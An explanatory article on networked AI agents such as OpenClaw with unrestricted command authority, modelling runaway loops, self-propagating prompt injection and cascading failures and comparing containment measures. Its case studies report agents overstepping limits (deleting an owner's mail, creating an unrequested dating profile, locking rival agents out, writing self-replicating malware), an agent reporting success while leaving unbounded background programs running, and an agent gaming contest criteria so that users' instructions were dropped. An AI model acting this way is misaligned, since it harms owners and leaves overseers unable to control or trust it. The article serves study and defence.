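# Networked AI agents with unlimited execution authority: runaway loops, self-propagation and cascading failures

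## What does it mean to give a networked agent unlimited execution authority?

An AI agent is a large language model that runs in a loop with tools, so that it acts, reads the result and acts again. The model alone is a program trained on huge amounts of text, and it can only continue a text. Tools let the agent open files, run commands and send messages. A networked agent can also reach other agents and other machines. Since late 2025 many people have run such agents on their own computers, often with permission to execute any command without asking first.

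The risk goes beyond a single bad command because an agent's output can become its own next input, or another agent's. A process that feeds itself in this way can continue when nobody wants it any more. Power grids, computer networks and stock markets all failed in this way before anyone connected a language model to them.

### How an agent works

An agent consists of a model, a set of tools, memory, and a harness, the ordinary program that ties them together.

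Suppose the owner of a website tells the agent that the site is down and asks it to find out why. The harness combines standing instructions, descriptions of the tools, notes from earlier sessions and the owner's request into one long text and sends it to the model. The model returns a request to use a tool, such as a command that prints the end of the server's log. The harness runs the command, adds the output to the text and sends everything back. The model then uses the log to produce another request, perhaps to restart the database. The cycle ends when the model writes an answer without requesting another tool, or when a person or a time limit stops it. OpenClaw's *Agent loop*, a page of documentation for one popular agent, divides the cycle into receiving the message, assembling the text, calling the model, running tools, delivering the reply and saving the record.

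The harness, not the model, executes actions, using whatever permissions the owner has given it, so authority is a property of the installation. The same model can be used in a chat window with no tools or given a command line that controls a server.

An agent has two kinds of memory. Its working memory is the text that the model receives at each step, which has a maximum length. When the text reaches that length, the harness replaces the older parts with a summary, which can omit an important instruction. Longer-lasting memory is stored in files that the harness reads back in later sessions, so a mistaken note can affect those sessions too.

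### OpenClaw and the case for letting it run

The Austrian software engineer Peter Steinberger released OpenClaw, then under another name, in November 2025. It is free, and anyone may read and change its code. It runs on the owner's computer and calls a language model from a supplier the owner chooses. By late February 2026 it had over 200,000 stars (a kind of public bookmark) on the code-hosting site GitHub, according to *Uncovering Security Threats and Architecting Defenses in Autonomous Agents* (Ying, Yang and colleagues, 2026). Version 2.0 followed at the end of August, with changes to installation, memory, automations, security and collaboration features listed in InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* (2026).

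OpenClaw's central process, which its developers call the Gateway, receives messages, keeps the schedule and passes work to one or more agents. Ying and colleagues count more than twenty messaging channels, including WhatsApp, Slack and Signal. Companion programs on phones and Macs give the agent access to the camera, screen recording and location. The agent operates its own web browser, keeps its memory on the local disk, and can load third-party add-ons called "skills". It can also start work without receiving a message. According to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration*, setup creates one job that normally wakes the agent every 30 minutes to check whether anything needs doing.

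People give agents this much authority because agents are more useful with it. OpenClaw is most useful with complete access to its owner's digital life, according to the security news site Krebs on Security (2026). The security firm Snyk pointed to parents who built websites from a phone while putting a baby to sleep, and to engineers whose agents fixed failing tests and submitted the code while the engineers were away from their desks. None of that works if the agent stops every minute to ask for approval, because the owner then has to stay at the keyboard. Jamieson O'Reilly, a professional security tester whom Krebs on Security quotes, expects wide adoption "regardless of the security tradeoffs involved".

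### Four things that "unlimited" can mean

Execution authority is the set of actions an agent can carry out without anyone's approval. "Unlimited" can refer to the commands the agent can run, the credentials it can use, the network addresses it can reach or the number of actions it can take. An installation can be unlimited in one of these respects and tightly restricted in another.

In the most literal sense, unlimited execution authority means that an agent can run any command on the machine. It does this through a shell, a text interface through which a user can start any program. An agent with a shell isn't limited to the tools its designers planned for, because it can write a new program and run it. OpenClaw lets the owner block all commands, permit a list of known-safe ones, require human approval for each new kind, have an automatic reviewer check commands before a human is asked,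 or skip the prompts. OpenClaw's *The trust boundary* reports that, by default, commands run on the host computer without prompts and the sandbox, an environment sealed off from the rest of the machine, is off. In their security guide, OpenClaw's developers say they left out the prompts intentionally, for a computer with one trusted owner. The agent is still limited to what the owner's user account can do. Once the owner has paired a Mac with the Gateway, the agent can run commands on that machine too, and the pairing adds no approval step for each command.

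Credentials let the agent act on systems beyond the computer. A credential is a password, key or token that allows its bearer to act as the owner, so an agent that can read a file containing a key can use it wherever the key is accepted, including in the owner's mail, on rented servers and in a company's code. OpenClaw keeps its credentials on the machine where, by default, the commands also run. OpenClaw's *Nested sub-agents and authentication* describes shared login profiles that stay available to every agent, with no setting to exclude one. In a cursory search, O'Reilly found hundreds of installations exposed on the open internet, and he warned that a misconfigured one can give an outsider every credential the agent uses and months of private messages.

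An agent that can contact any network address can fetch pages, upload files and write to other agents, but it also takes in text that strangers wrote. That text may contain a prompt injection, an instruction that the agent wrongly follows as though it came from its owner. OpenClaw's developers concede that prompt injection remains unsolved. Simon Willison, co-creator of the Django web framework, calls it the "lethal trifecta" when an agent has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out, because an attacker can then trick the agent into handing the data over.

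The network also supplies shared channels, meaning anything that one agent can write to and another can read, such as a message, a file, a code repository, a package server or a market price. Some exist before the owner has set anything up. For example, agents on one Gateway can message each other by default, according to OpenClaw's *Tool and agent permissions*.

An agent's authority can also be unlimited in quantity, with no limit on time, money, or the number of sub-agents, the helpers to which it hands parts of its task. OpenClaw sets loose limits on these. One attempt by one model may last 48 hours, a fallback model that takes over gets another 48, and the owner can switch the limit off. Longer runs also tend to cost more, because suppliers usually charge by the amount of text a model processes. Sub-agents may start their own sub-agents, down to five levels, and each agent may have five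 active children. That would allow 3,905 sub-agents (5 + 25 + 125 + 625 + 3,125), but another default limits the number running at once to eight. This slows the work but does little to limit the total, since a new sub-agent can start whenever an old one finishes. In at least one version of OpenClaw, sub-agents also had no time limit unless the owner set one. Scheduled jobs keep running after the task that created them has ended.

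A parent agent can pass its authority to sub-agents along with the work. Anthropic warns in the documentation for its agent-building kit that when a parent agent runs without approval prompts, all its sub-agents do too, and developers cannot exempt individual sub-agents.

By this measure, a fresh OpenClaw installation can run almost any command, has whatever credentials its owner gives it, and has limits on its sub-agents. The combination matters more than any single permission. An agent that can run any command inside a sealed container with no network connection can damage little except the container, while an agent with no shell but access to a mailbox can write to all of its owner's contacts. Security engineers have long recommended the opposite of unlimited authority, least privilege, which gives each program only the permissions its current task needs.

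### Loops, self-propagation and cascades

A runaway loop is a process whose output triggers more of the same process, with no condition that ends it. The simplest kind occurs within a single device. If an outdoor lamp's light sensor is mounted in the lamp's own beam, the lamp comes on at dusk, the sensor detects the light and switches the lamp off, and the returning darkness switches it on again. Every agent runs in a loop by design, and if nothing ends that loop, a failed command can have the same effect. The error message prompts another attempt, which produces another error message.

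A loop can also run between agents. Suppose two colleagues go on holiday and both switch on automatic e-mail replies. A message from one mailbox triggers a reply from the other, which triggers another reply, and the exchange continues until one of them returns. Both mailboxes are working as designed, so inspecting either one alone would not reveal a fault. Mail programs commonly prevent this by answering each sender only once in a given period. OpenClaw gives its agents a similar safeguard, a special reply that tells the harness to send nothing, but unlike the mail rule, it works only when the model produces that reply.

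Self-propagation occurs when each affected agent or machine passes on what affected it. A chain letter spreads this way because it contains a request to copy it, and every recipient who complies becomes a sender. A worm is a program, or a text acting on agents, that spreads this way from host to host. A chain letter needs new recipients to keep spreading, unlike a loop, which can continue forever between two mailboxes.

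A cascading failure is a failure in one part of a system that causes failures in others, which cause more. When a power line fails, its load shifts to neighbouring lines. If those overload, they shut down too and shift a larger load to the remaining lines. Unlike self-propagation, a cascade doesn't require anything to copy itself, and each part may fail in a different way. *Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom*, on Schneier on Security, opens with a fictional example set in 2028. A bug takes down a large internet provider, and its customers' agents respond by renting servers elsewhere. Agents at the other providers mistake the rush for an attack and lock new customers out. Companies fall back on their own machines, electricity demand jumps, and the power utilities' agents order rolling blackouts. The story isn't evidence of how likely such a cascade is, but it illustrates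 how one could spread between industries while each agent is "doing exactly what it's meant to".

These processes often fizzle out. Whether one grows depends, roughly, on how much new activity each round sets off.

### Accident, attack and unsanctioned pursuit

Any of these processes can begin by accident, through an attack, or because an agent pursues its task by means its owner never allowed.

In late February 2026 Summer Yue, director of safety and alignment at Meta's "superintelligence" lab, watched OpenClaw mass-delete the messages in her inbox, although she had told it to confirm before acting. According to Krebs on Security, she could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer. Ying and colleagues, in what appears to be an account of the same incident, attribute the deletions to the model's limited working memory. A large volume of e-mail filled the model's context window,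 so the software compressed the older text and lost the owner's restriction. On that account the deletions were accidental, since neither the owner nor any outsider wanted them.

In an attack, an outsider intends the outcome. In January 2026, someone used a prompt injection against an agent that the makers of Cline, an AI coding assistant, had assigned to sort incoming user reports. The intruder then tampered with an official update, and thousands of computers received a copy of OpenClaw, with full system access, that their owners had never requested. The Krebs on Security account doesn't describe any further spread from those computers. They all got OpenClaw through the same compromised update, so the attack was large but not self-propagating.

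Unsanctioned pursuit is harder to define. Press reports in February 2026 described a computer science student who had set up an OpenClaw agent to explore its abilities and to join platforms built for agents. He later discovered that it had created a profile for him on an experimental dating service and was screening possible matches. There was no sign of an attacker or an ordinary malfunction. The agent's actions fitted a very broad reading of its task, but the student had not authorised them.

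A detail that no bystander sees can determine whether a case is unsanctioned pursuit or an accident. If Yue's restriction had still been in the model's working text when the deletions began, her case would look much more like unsanctioned pursuit, even though her inbox would have ended up just as empty. The right remedy depends on the cause. A filter that catches injected instructions doesn't help when the software has dropped an instruction, but limits on what the agent can touch apply in either case. OpenClaw's developers advise owners to assume that the model can be manipulated and to restrict the possible damage in advance.

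How much of the danger from networked agents comes from the agents themselves, and how much from the way people connect them? The first depends on capability, which is what an agent can do if it tries. The second depends on system dynamics, which is how a system's behaviour develops over time from its connections, delays and feedback. Two mail programs with no intelligence can flood each other with messages. A more capable agent has more ways to cause harm, but perhaps also a better chance of noticing that it should stop.

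## When does a loop or a spreading failure grow, and when does it die out?

Two mailboxes that answer each other automatically create a loop that neither grows nor dies out, because each message triggers one more. If a third mailbox joins and all three reply to everyone on the thread, each message triggers two more, and the tenth round brings 1,024 messages. The loop now grows because each message sets off more new ones, even though the programs are the same.

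Much of the theory of runaway processes concerns that number and the point where it crosses 1. Four simple models apply it to loops, contagion, overload and herding, and a different factor determines the crossing point in each.

### Loop gain

Loop gain, written g, is how much activity one round of a loop causes in the next. If u is the new work that arrives from outside in every round, then

activity next round = g × activity now + u.

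Suppose people post u = 10 requests an hour on a board that a group of agents reads, and each post leads the agents to write an average of g = 0.8 further posts in the following hour. The board gets 10 posts in the first hour, 18 in the second and 24.4 in the third, and the traffic rises towards 50 posts an hour and levels off. That level is u/(1 − g), or 5u when g = 0.8. If the people stop posting, the traffic drops by a fifth every hour and halves in about three hours.

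With g = 1.1, traffic never levels off. It grows by a tenth each round even after people stop adding to it, so it doubles in a little over seven rounds and is more than a hundred times its original size after fifty. At g = 1, existing activity never fades, and new activity adds to it. This happens when an agent makes one more attempt after every error message.

A loop with a gain below 1 can still be expensive. Traffic settles at 10u for g = 0.9 and at 100u for g = 0.99, so a slight change in how often agents reply greatly changes the bill when g is near 1. How fast traffic grows also depends on how long a round takes. At g = 1.1, agents that wake every 30 minutes, as OpenClaw's normally do, would need more than three and a half hours to double their traffic, while agents that answer within ten seconds would need a little over a minute.

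When a loop involves several agents, its gain depends on all of them together. Suppose agent B sends two messages for each one it receives from agent A, and A answers 30% of B's messages with one message each. Each trip round the loop multiplies the traffic by 2 × 0.3 = 0.6, so the traffic dies out. If A starts answering 60% of B's messages, the gain rises to 1.2 and the traffic grows, even though B behaves as before.

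For larger groups, researchers record each agent's effect on every other agent in a table, or matrix, and calculate its spectral radius, which takes the place of g. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) applies this equation to false statements that pass between language models. The statements fade when the spectral radius is below 1. *Contagion Networks* (2026) estimates the spectral radius for models that pick up one another's preferences when evaluating work. The estimates were about 1.00 for a chain of identical models, 1.40 when every model was connected to every other, and 1.30 for a network of different models. These estimates are rough, because in practice the chain damped the preferences slightly.

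The spectral radius can also be misleading. *Predictive Maps of Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) compares a chain, a star and a mesh. The chain had the smallest spectral radius but the largest accumulated error, because each agent added its own random mistakes to what it received. The spectral radius measures how an existing disturbance grows and does not count new ones. Roughly, in terms of the equation above, error can still build up when g is low if every step adds a large u.

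### Spread from one agent to the next

Self-propagation needs new hosts, so it is natural to count agents rather than messages. The reproduction number, R, is the average number of further agents or machines that each affected one affects. In the simplest case, R is the number of contacts times the chance of transmission per contact.

If an agent's notes reach 20 others, and each has a 4% chance of adopting what the notes contain and passing it on, R is 20 × 0.04 = 0.8. The first agent affects 0.8 others on average, and those affect another 0.64, so the total, counting the first agent, is 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … = 5. The same sum gave 5u for the message board. Mathematicians call this kind of spread a branching process. Francis Galton posed the problem in 1873 to find out how surnames go extinct, and physicists later used the same model for neutrons in a chain reaction.

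If the chance rises from 4% to 6%, R becomes 1.2. Each generation is then 20% larger than the last on average, but a single case may still die out. If the number of agents each case affects varies randomly, following a Poisson distribution, 30% of first cases affect no other agents, and some others start a short chain that dies out. The probability s that one case causes a large outbreak satisfies s = 1 − e^(−Rs), because an outbreak fails only if every chain the first case starts also fails. For R = 1.2, s is about 31%.

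Chance also affects how far a failure spreads when R is below 1. At R = 0.8, about 45% of first cases spread to no other agent, but the total number of cases has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 10. An operator who sees a cluster of thirty affected agents therefore can't conclude that R is above 1.

*Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026), from Tencent's Zhuque Lab, models separately how often an agent drifts into unsafe behaviour unprompted and how readily other agents adopt that behaviour. Suppose one decision in a million goes wrong and a fleet of agents makes ten million decisions. That gives about ten first cases. If each has a 31% chance of starting a large outbreak, the chance that none does is about 2%. Making first failures rarer delays a large outbreak but does not change R.

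Wu and colleagues also account for time. In their model, contacts are the handoffs that an affected session (one run of an agent, with its own working text) makes before it recovers or someone isolates or resets it. A session that hands its text to four others an hour and stays affected for five hours makes 20 contacts. If someone resets it after three hours, it makes 12. At a 6% chance of adoption, that reset lowers R from 1.2 to 0.72 without any change to the AI model or the network.

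### An outbreak model with published numbers

Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, put measured rates into a branching process. Most of their paper concerns agents that trade shares, including a simulated market of them, but the outbreak model fits any agents that read one another's messages. It starts with one compromised agent. Every affected agent's message reaches k readers, the fan-out of the channel, and each reader has a probability p of following the planted instruction and passing it on. R is then k × p. The probability q that the whole thing dies out is the smallest solution between 0 and 1 of

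q = (1 − p + pq)^k.

The term in brackets is the probability that one reader does not cause an outbreak. Either the instruction fails on that reader (1 − p), or it succeeds and starts a line that later dies out (pq). This must hold for all k readers, so the term is raised to the power k. The probability of an outbreak is 1 − q.

For p, Wang and Saxena take published success rates of prompt injection against three models:

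| Model | Success rate | Readers needed for R above 1 | Outbreak chance with 10 readers | Outbreak chance with 20 readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10.7% | 10 | 14% | 85% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 27.2% | 4 | 95% | over 99% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 29.6% | 4 | 97% | over 99% |

These percentages rest on strong assumptions. The spread model treats every hop as independent and the network as a tree, in which no two branches reach the same reader, so it describes only the early phase of spread. The injection tests measured whether an AI model follows a planted instruction, but to spread the instruction the model must also pass it on. Wang and Saxena therefore call the rates upper reference points. If only half of the agents that follow the instruction also pass it on, the critical fan-out for Claude Opus 4.6 rises from 10 to 19, and the outbreak chance with 20 readers drops from 85%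 to about 13%. Because of these limitations, and because newer models have since replaced all three, the table isn't worth much as a forecast.

The multiplication behind it, R = k × p, is more reliable. Because only the product matters, making a model ten times as resistant to injection doesn't lower R if its channel also reaches ten times as many readers. On a forum where every agent reads every post, the fan-out k is the number of agents minus one, so each new agent raises R. If p is 10.7%, R exceeds 1 once the forum has more than ten agents.

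Some harm spreads between agents without any instruction being copied. Wang and Saxena describe a compromised trading agent whose sales push down a price. Other agents see the lower price and sell for their own sensible reasons, which pushes it down further. The planted text has a reproduction number of zero because it never leaves the first agent.

### Overload and retries

Overload can spread a failure without anything being copied. Suppose four servers share traffic equally, each running at 80% of its capacity, and one breaks down. The other three must now carry its share, which raises each to 107%. If servers crash when they exceed their capacity, the next crash raises the remaining two to 160%, and another raises the last one to 320%. If the four servers had started at 70%, the first breakdown would have raised the other three to only 93%, and no more would have crashed.

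A group of N servers with evenly shared load survives the loss of one if each runs below (N − 1)/N of its capacity, which is 75% for four servers. Servers at 74% and 76% look much the same from day to day, so the difference may show only when one fails.

Once an overloaded service starts crashing, traffic has to fall far below the level that triggered the crashes before it can recover. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter of the company's book on running large services, describes a service that is healthy at 10,000 requests a second and begins to crash at 11,000. Cutting traffic to 9,000 will almost certainly not help, because most of the servers are down by then and each one that restarts receives far more traffic than it can handle. If a tenth of them are healthy, traffic has to fall to about 1,000 requests a second before the service can recover. At 9,000, the service may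 therefore be working or broken, depending on whether it had already started crashing.

Retries make overload worse because they turn failures into extra traffic. If a request passes through three layers of software and each layer makes up to three attempts, one request at the top can become 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 requests to the failing component at the bottom. Google's example has four attempts per layer, which makes 64. An agent that tries again when a tool returns an error adds another layer on top of any retries in the harness and the tool. The extra traffic doesn't appear when every first attempt succeeds.

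Retries can also cause more retries. Google describes a server that can handle 10,000 requests a second and receives 10,100. It rejects 100, which are retried a second later along with the next 10,100, so it then rejects 200, then 300. In terms of loop gain, g is 1 and u is 100, so the backlog grows linearly. It grows faster once the server spends much of its capacity rejecting requests, or crashes and its load shifts to other servers.

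### When one neighbour is not enough

In a branching process, a single contact can be enough to spread a failure, but an agent choosing between two answers may well ignore one agent that disagrees and give way to three. *A simple model of global cascades on random networks* (Watts, 2002) analyses a rule of this kind, in which a node switches state permanently once a certain fraction of its neighbours have switched. With a threshold of 18%, a node with five neighbours switches after one of them has (20%), while a node with ten needs two.

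Watts calls a node vulnerable if one tipped neighbour is enough to tip it. A cascade that starts small can spread only through vulnerable nodes, so it can grow large only if those nodes are linked together across the network. The test for this resembles a reproduction number. It is the average number of onward links from a neighbour reached by a random link, counting zero if that neighbour isn't vulnerable. Large cascades are possible when this average exceeds 1.

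For a random network with a threshold of 18%, the formula gives 0.5 when nodes have half a connection on average, 1.73 when they have four, and 0.34 when they have eight. Large cascades are possible only when the average is between about one and about six. With fewer connections, there are too few routes for a failure to spread, and with more, each node has so many untipped neighbours that one tipped neighbour is rarely enough to tip it. Adding connections always raises R in the branching model, but in this model it can stop the spread.

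Near the upper edge of the window, however, a long record of harmless failures is weak evidence that a network is safe. Watts found that nearly every shock there died out at once, but in one series of 1,000 trials, a single shock set off a large cascade that spread through the whole system. Nothing distinguished that shock from the others beforehand. The cascade grew so large because, once enough vulnerable nodes had tipped, even the stable ones had several tipped neighbours and tipped too.

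Whether agents behave like Watts's nodes depends on what is spreading. A prompt injection spreads as a branching process, because it needs only one agent to follow one message. A mistaken opinion may need several supporters before another agent adopts it, as in Watts's model. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) adds that social influence produces a cascade only if the agents' choices feed back into what they see. This condition is already built into the threshold rule. Whether the group then corrects itself depends on how strong that influence is compared with independent judgement.

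### What the models leave out

A branching process never runs out of targets, unlike a real population. In the usual epidemic equations, a spread with R = 1.2 in a closed, evenly mixed group stops after affecting about 31% of the members if recovery brings immunity. Agents may not get that benefit, because Wu and colleagues point out that recovery gives a session no lasting immunity, since a fresh session can pick up the same text again. Without immunity, the share of sessions affected at any one time settles at 1 − 1/R, or about 17%, and stays there as long as conditions remain the same. *EVOMAL* (2026), which studies coding agents that reuse a library of stored skills, leaves saturation out of its branching model and holds the rates constant from round to round.

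An average also hides how unevenly agents spread things. If a tenth of them affect 12 others each on average and the rest affect none, R is still 1.2, but the chance of a large outbreak from a randomly chosen first case falls from 31% to about 3%, though it is still 31% if the first case is one of the busy tenth. Even in the plain R = 1.2 example, chance alone means that 30% of affected agents pass nothing on and the most active fifth cause about 47% of the spread. Differences between agents add to this unevenness. In the experiments of *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), where assistants are linked only by the documents their users exchange, a chain stops wherever an assistant fails to retain the planted text or to reproduce it in what it writes. Human disease also spreads unevenly, and *Quantifying superspreading for COVID-19 using Poisson mixture distributions* notes that when transmission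 varies from person to person, large outbreaks can occur even with R below 1.

Whether a failure keeps growing depends partly on whether the agents that spread it most are also the most exposed to it. *The counterintuitive implications of superspreading diseases* explains that people with many contacts tend to catch a disease early and stop spreading it early, after which growth slows, whereas people who are more infectious can drive it throughout. An agent that reads and writes on every channel resembles the person with many contacts. According to earlier work on computer viruses that Wang and Saxena cite, the threshold for lasting spread falls towards zero in networks with a few enormous hubs. Watts found that uneven connections make a network less vulnerable to random shocks. These results are compatible because a hub in Watts's model is hard to tip, since each neighbour is a small share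 of its connections, while a hub in a contagion model is the easiest node to reach.

The formulas also assume that each reader fails independently, but agents that run on the same model tend to fail on the same text. Suppose half the agents have a 2% chance of passing something on and the other half have a 10% chance, and each agent has 20 contacts, all in its own half. The average chance is 6%, which may look low, but R is 0.4 in the first half and 2 in the second, where the failure can grow.

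Finally, R changes while the process is running. It falls when people notice a problem and shut agents down, and rises when an agent starts sub-agents or finds a new message board. If each contact has a 4% chance of passing the problem on, going from 20 contacts to 30 raises R from 0.8 to 1.2. Wu and colleagues allow for these changes by letting the network of contacts vary over time and counting a link only when one session takes in text that another produced. Estimating the values would require measurements from a running cluster of agents, which they don't yet have. They warn against estimating R from a test of a single handoff.

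### What containment changes

Each broad kind of containment acts on a different quantity, and the examples above give an idea of the size of the effect.

| Containment | Quantity it changes | Effect in the examples |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on replies, retries or rounds | Loop gain | Two attempts per layer instead of three: 27 requests become 8 |
| Separate networks, fewer readers per channel | Contacts | 15 contacts instead of 20, at 6%: R falls from 1.2 to 0.9 |
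| Training against injected instructions, message filters | Chance of passing on | 4% instead of 6%: R falls from 1.2 to 0.8 |
| Faster detection and reset | Time spent affected, and so contacts | Three hours instead of five: R falls from 1.2 to 0.72 |
| Spare capacity, turning away excess requests | Load per server | 70% instead of 80%: survivors carry 93% instead of 107% |
| Independent checks before an agent follows others | Share of vulnerable nodes, by raising the threshold | 22% instead of 18%, with four connections: 1.73 falls to 0.95 |
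| Preventing the first failure | Outside input u, or the number of first cases | Half as many first cases, with R unchanged |

Least privilege can fall under more than one row. It reduces the harm each affected agent can do, but it lowers R only if the removed permission was a route to other agents. A circuit breaker can temporarily bring contacts or gain to zero, but only after the process has reached the breaker's limit.

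Some of these measures limit one kind of failure but make another more likely. Shutting down a faulty server helps contain contagion, but if four servers are each running at 80% of capacity, shutting one down overloads the other three and brings them down too. Cutting connections lowers R, but in Watts's example, going from eight connections per node to four moves the network from outside the cascade window into the middle of it.

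## How do agents fall into runaway loops when nobody attacks them?

An ordinary instruction can start a loop. In February 2026, researchers told an OpenClaw agent to check its e-mail and respond when appropriate, and it kept replying to messages it had already answered. The instruction didn't specify when a message counted as dealt with, so an old message could prompt a new reply at every check. The researchers took several days to get the instructions right. They first had the agent devise its own way to track its replies, and eventually restricted it to unread mail.

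*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes this loop and several others. Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks using a small group of agents and trying to break them. They caused some of the loops on purpose, but with requests that an owner might plausibly make.

### Six agents in a laboratory

Each of the six agents ran around the clock on its own virtual machine, a simulated computer separate from the researchers' own. Four used Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and two used Claude Opus 4.6. They had e-mail accounts, memory that lasted between sessions, and access to Discord, a group-chat service where they talked with their owners, other researchers and, in some cases, one another. They could run any shell command, in some cases with administrator rights, and could rewrite their own standing instructions. The researchers knowingly ignored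 OpenClaw's security advice that its agents aren't meant for use by several people at once.

The loops occurred even though people initiated most of what the agents did. The agents could also act at the half-hourly check or when a scheduled job came due, but they rarely created scheduled jobs unless their owner told them to. They tended to ask for detailed instructions even after an owner told them to act autonomously. Many scheduled jobs also failed to run until a software update on 10 February.

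The work on loops began with a false alarm. Two agents, Ash and Flux, seemed to be answering each other endlessly, and their owner panicked and shut Flux down. But a person had been prompting them to write more every few messages. The exchange had a loop gain below 1, so it would have died out without this prompting, but such an exchange can look just like a runaway loop to someone watching the channel.

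The researchers then tried to produce a real one, in four attempts. In each, someone other than the owner made the request.

One request was to look for recently changed files and keep checking until nothing had changed, a stopping condition that Ash could meet. Ash found one changed file, kept checking at growing intervals for about three minutes, and stopped.

The researcher next told Ash to write the time of its last check into a file and to monitor that same file, so every check changed the file being checked. Ash wrote two small programs to run the loop in its place, one to watch the file and one to update it. It left both running in the background with nothing to end them and reported that the setup was complete. When the researcher asked what would happen with ten such files, Ash listed wasted resources and the difficulty of shutting everything down later. But it left the two programs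 running and offered to build a version that could handle more files.

These background programs are the clearest self-sustaining process in the study. A looping agent calls the model again each round, which gives the model another chance to recognise the problem, but these programs run without the model. They are also easy to overlook, because the conversation that produced them ended with a report of success.

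A request to compare notes with Flux led to a stranger loop. Flux mistook its own earlier posts for messages from a second copy of itself and began posting its source code to compare with the copy's. Ash correctly described the mistake but didn't intervene. After about six minutes, Flux resolved the confusion and ended the exchange.

Finally, a researcher told both agents to answer whatever the other posted with a comment and a further question. An agent that follows this instruction sends one message for every message it receives, which makes the loop gain 1. The two agents continued this exchange for about an hour. They designed a coordination procedure and saved it as a skill, and Flux created a scheduled job to check indefinitely for new messages from Ash. Both agents then stopped their relay jobs without anyone telling them to.

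The original February text of *Agents of Chaos* reported that this exchange lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) before the owner intervened. The paper has since been checked against the agents' logs, with a public page of suggested corrections, and its current text puts the length at one hour. The difference is important because the loop in the current account ended without a person stepping in. Even the nine-day version would have used little compute, at fewer than 300 tokens an hour.

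Agents also drained resources without looping. One researcher asked two agents, Doug and Mira, to remember all their conversations with her, and each created a file that grew with every exchange. She then sent a series of e-mails with attachments of about 10 megabytes each. The mail server stopped working after the tenth, when only about 100 megabytes had arrived, and the owner had received no warning about the growing storage. Unlike a loop, this growth needed a new message from her at every step and would have stopped when she stopped writing.

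In another case, Ash tried to stop responding but couldn't. A researcher whose name it had published kept pressing it for ever larger concessions. Ash announced more than a dozen times that it was done responding, but it answered again whenever someone new addressed it. It couldn't mute the channel, and promising to be silent doesn't change how the harness handles the next message.

The e-mail loop, the relay, the two background programs and Flux's job for polling Ash could all continue without further messages from a person, but each grew out of a person's request. Shapira and colleagues wanted to show that such things can happen, which takes only one example, and did not try to measure how often they do.

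### Three agents and one program

In the laboratory cases the agents mostly cooperated with whoever was asking, but agents can also keep a loop going by working against each other. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers asked three copies of the same Claude model to move the server side of a program from Python to another language, a different one for each agent. The program ran on a machine that all three could reach, and none knew at the start that the others existed. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes for every model it tested.

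The three agents had incompatible instructions, so each one interfered with the other two by carrying out its own task. Each agent found that something had replaced or stopped its work. None of them knew that the other two had conflicting instructions, so they lacked an innocent explanation for the interference. With every model tested, the agents quickly concluded that the others were impeding them on purpose.

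The agents then began to protect their own work and sabotage each other's. The interference had started as a side effect of three people's orders, so the agents were wrong at first to think it was deliberate. Now an agent that looked for evidence of deliberate sabotage would find it, and each act of retaliation gave the others a better reason to retaliate.

Agents then automated the conflict by writing programs that repeatedly found and stopped their rivals' processes, and some agents disguised their code as another agent's. Anthropic describes the results as increasingly aggressive and, in some cases, self-replicating malware. Automation speeds up the conflict because a program can respond without waiting for a model to assess the situation and reply. The conflict can also continue after an agent has turned to something else, as with the background programs that Ash left running.

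In many episodes one agent ended the conflict by force, removing the others' administrator rights or locking their accounts. This stops the loop because the others can no longer respond, but it lets whichever agent acted first choose the language. One copy of Claude Mythos Preview, considering such a step, noted that it might harm "real colleagues" and weighed that against "an infinite deploy war" that would make the live service unusable. Other episodes ended because all but one agent gave up.

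The remaining way out was a truce. Agents left each other notes in text files or in the descriptions attached to code changes. They explained their instructions, apologised, removed their hostile programs and asked for a human to decide. The fight had started because the agents didn't know that the others were following orders too, and they learned this from the notes.

How often this happened depended heavily on the model. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, most episodes ended by force or were among the dozens still unresolved when the four hours ran out. Most episodes with Claude Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models settled within two hours. Claude Mythos 5 reached a truce in about 118 of its 120 episodes (98%).

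That 98% reflects only how the episodes ended. In some episodes with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent locked the others out, then restored their access and made peace. On a real server, the lockout could have caused damage before access was restored. Anthropic concludes that models better at carrying out tasks aren't necessarily better at coordinating and can take forceful action sooner.

A truce also doesn't mean the users got what they asked for. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents agreed to hold a performance contest between the languages. In one, the agent working in Rust looked for criteria that would seem neutral to the others but probably favour Rust. It won, and the losers gave up their users' instructions without objecting. The agents had settled among themselves a question that their three users should have decided.

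### When a compromise is possible

Three target languages for one program leave little room for compromise. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied the more everyday case in which agents serve different people and compete for something they could sensibly share. The study, which came out of a research fellowship run by Anthropic, covers 77 scenarios in four simulated environments and up to five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba, usually with 20 runs per scenario in each arrangement.

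The study compares a team, in which every user has a separate agent, with a coordinator, a single agent that serves everybody. Both face the same requests and the same shortage, so the comparison shows what dividing the work between agents costs. These are the results for Claude Opus 5, with teams whose members could message each other:

| What the users share | Measure | Team | Coordinator | Best result with a fix |
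|---|---|---|---|---|
| An overnight budget of tokens for research jobs | Share of the best achievable value | 30% | 64% | Better than the coordinator with four or eight users, but not with sixteen |
| Test machines needed before a software release | Share of the best achievable value | 81% | 92% | 97% |
| A fully booked clinic calendar | Urgent patient seen in time, displaced patient rebooked | 70.5% | 84.3% | 95.4% |
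| A group food order or booking | One user's specific request honoured | About half the coordinator's rate | About twice the team's rate | 78.9% of failed runs rescued, against 45.5% for simply rerunning them |

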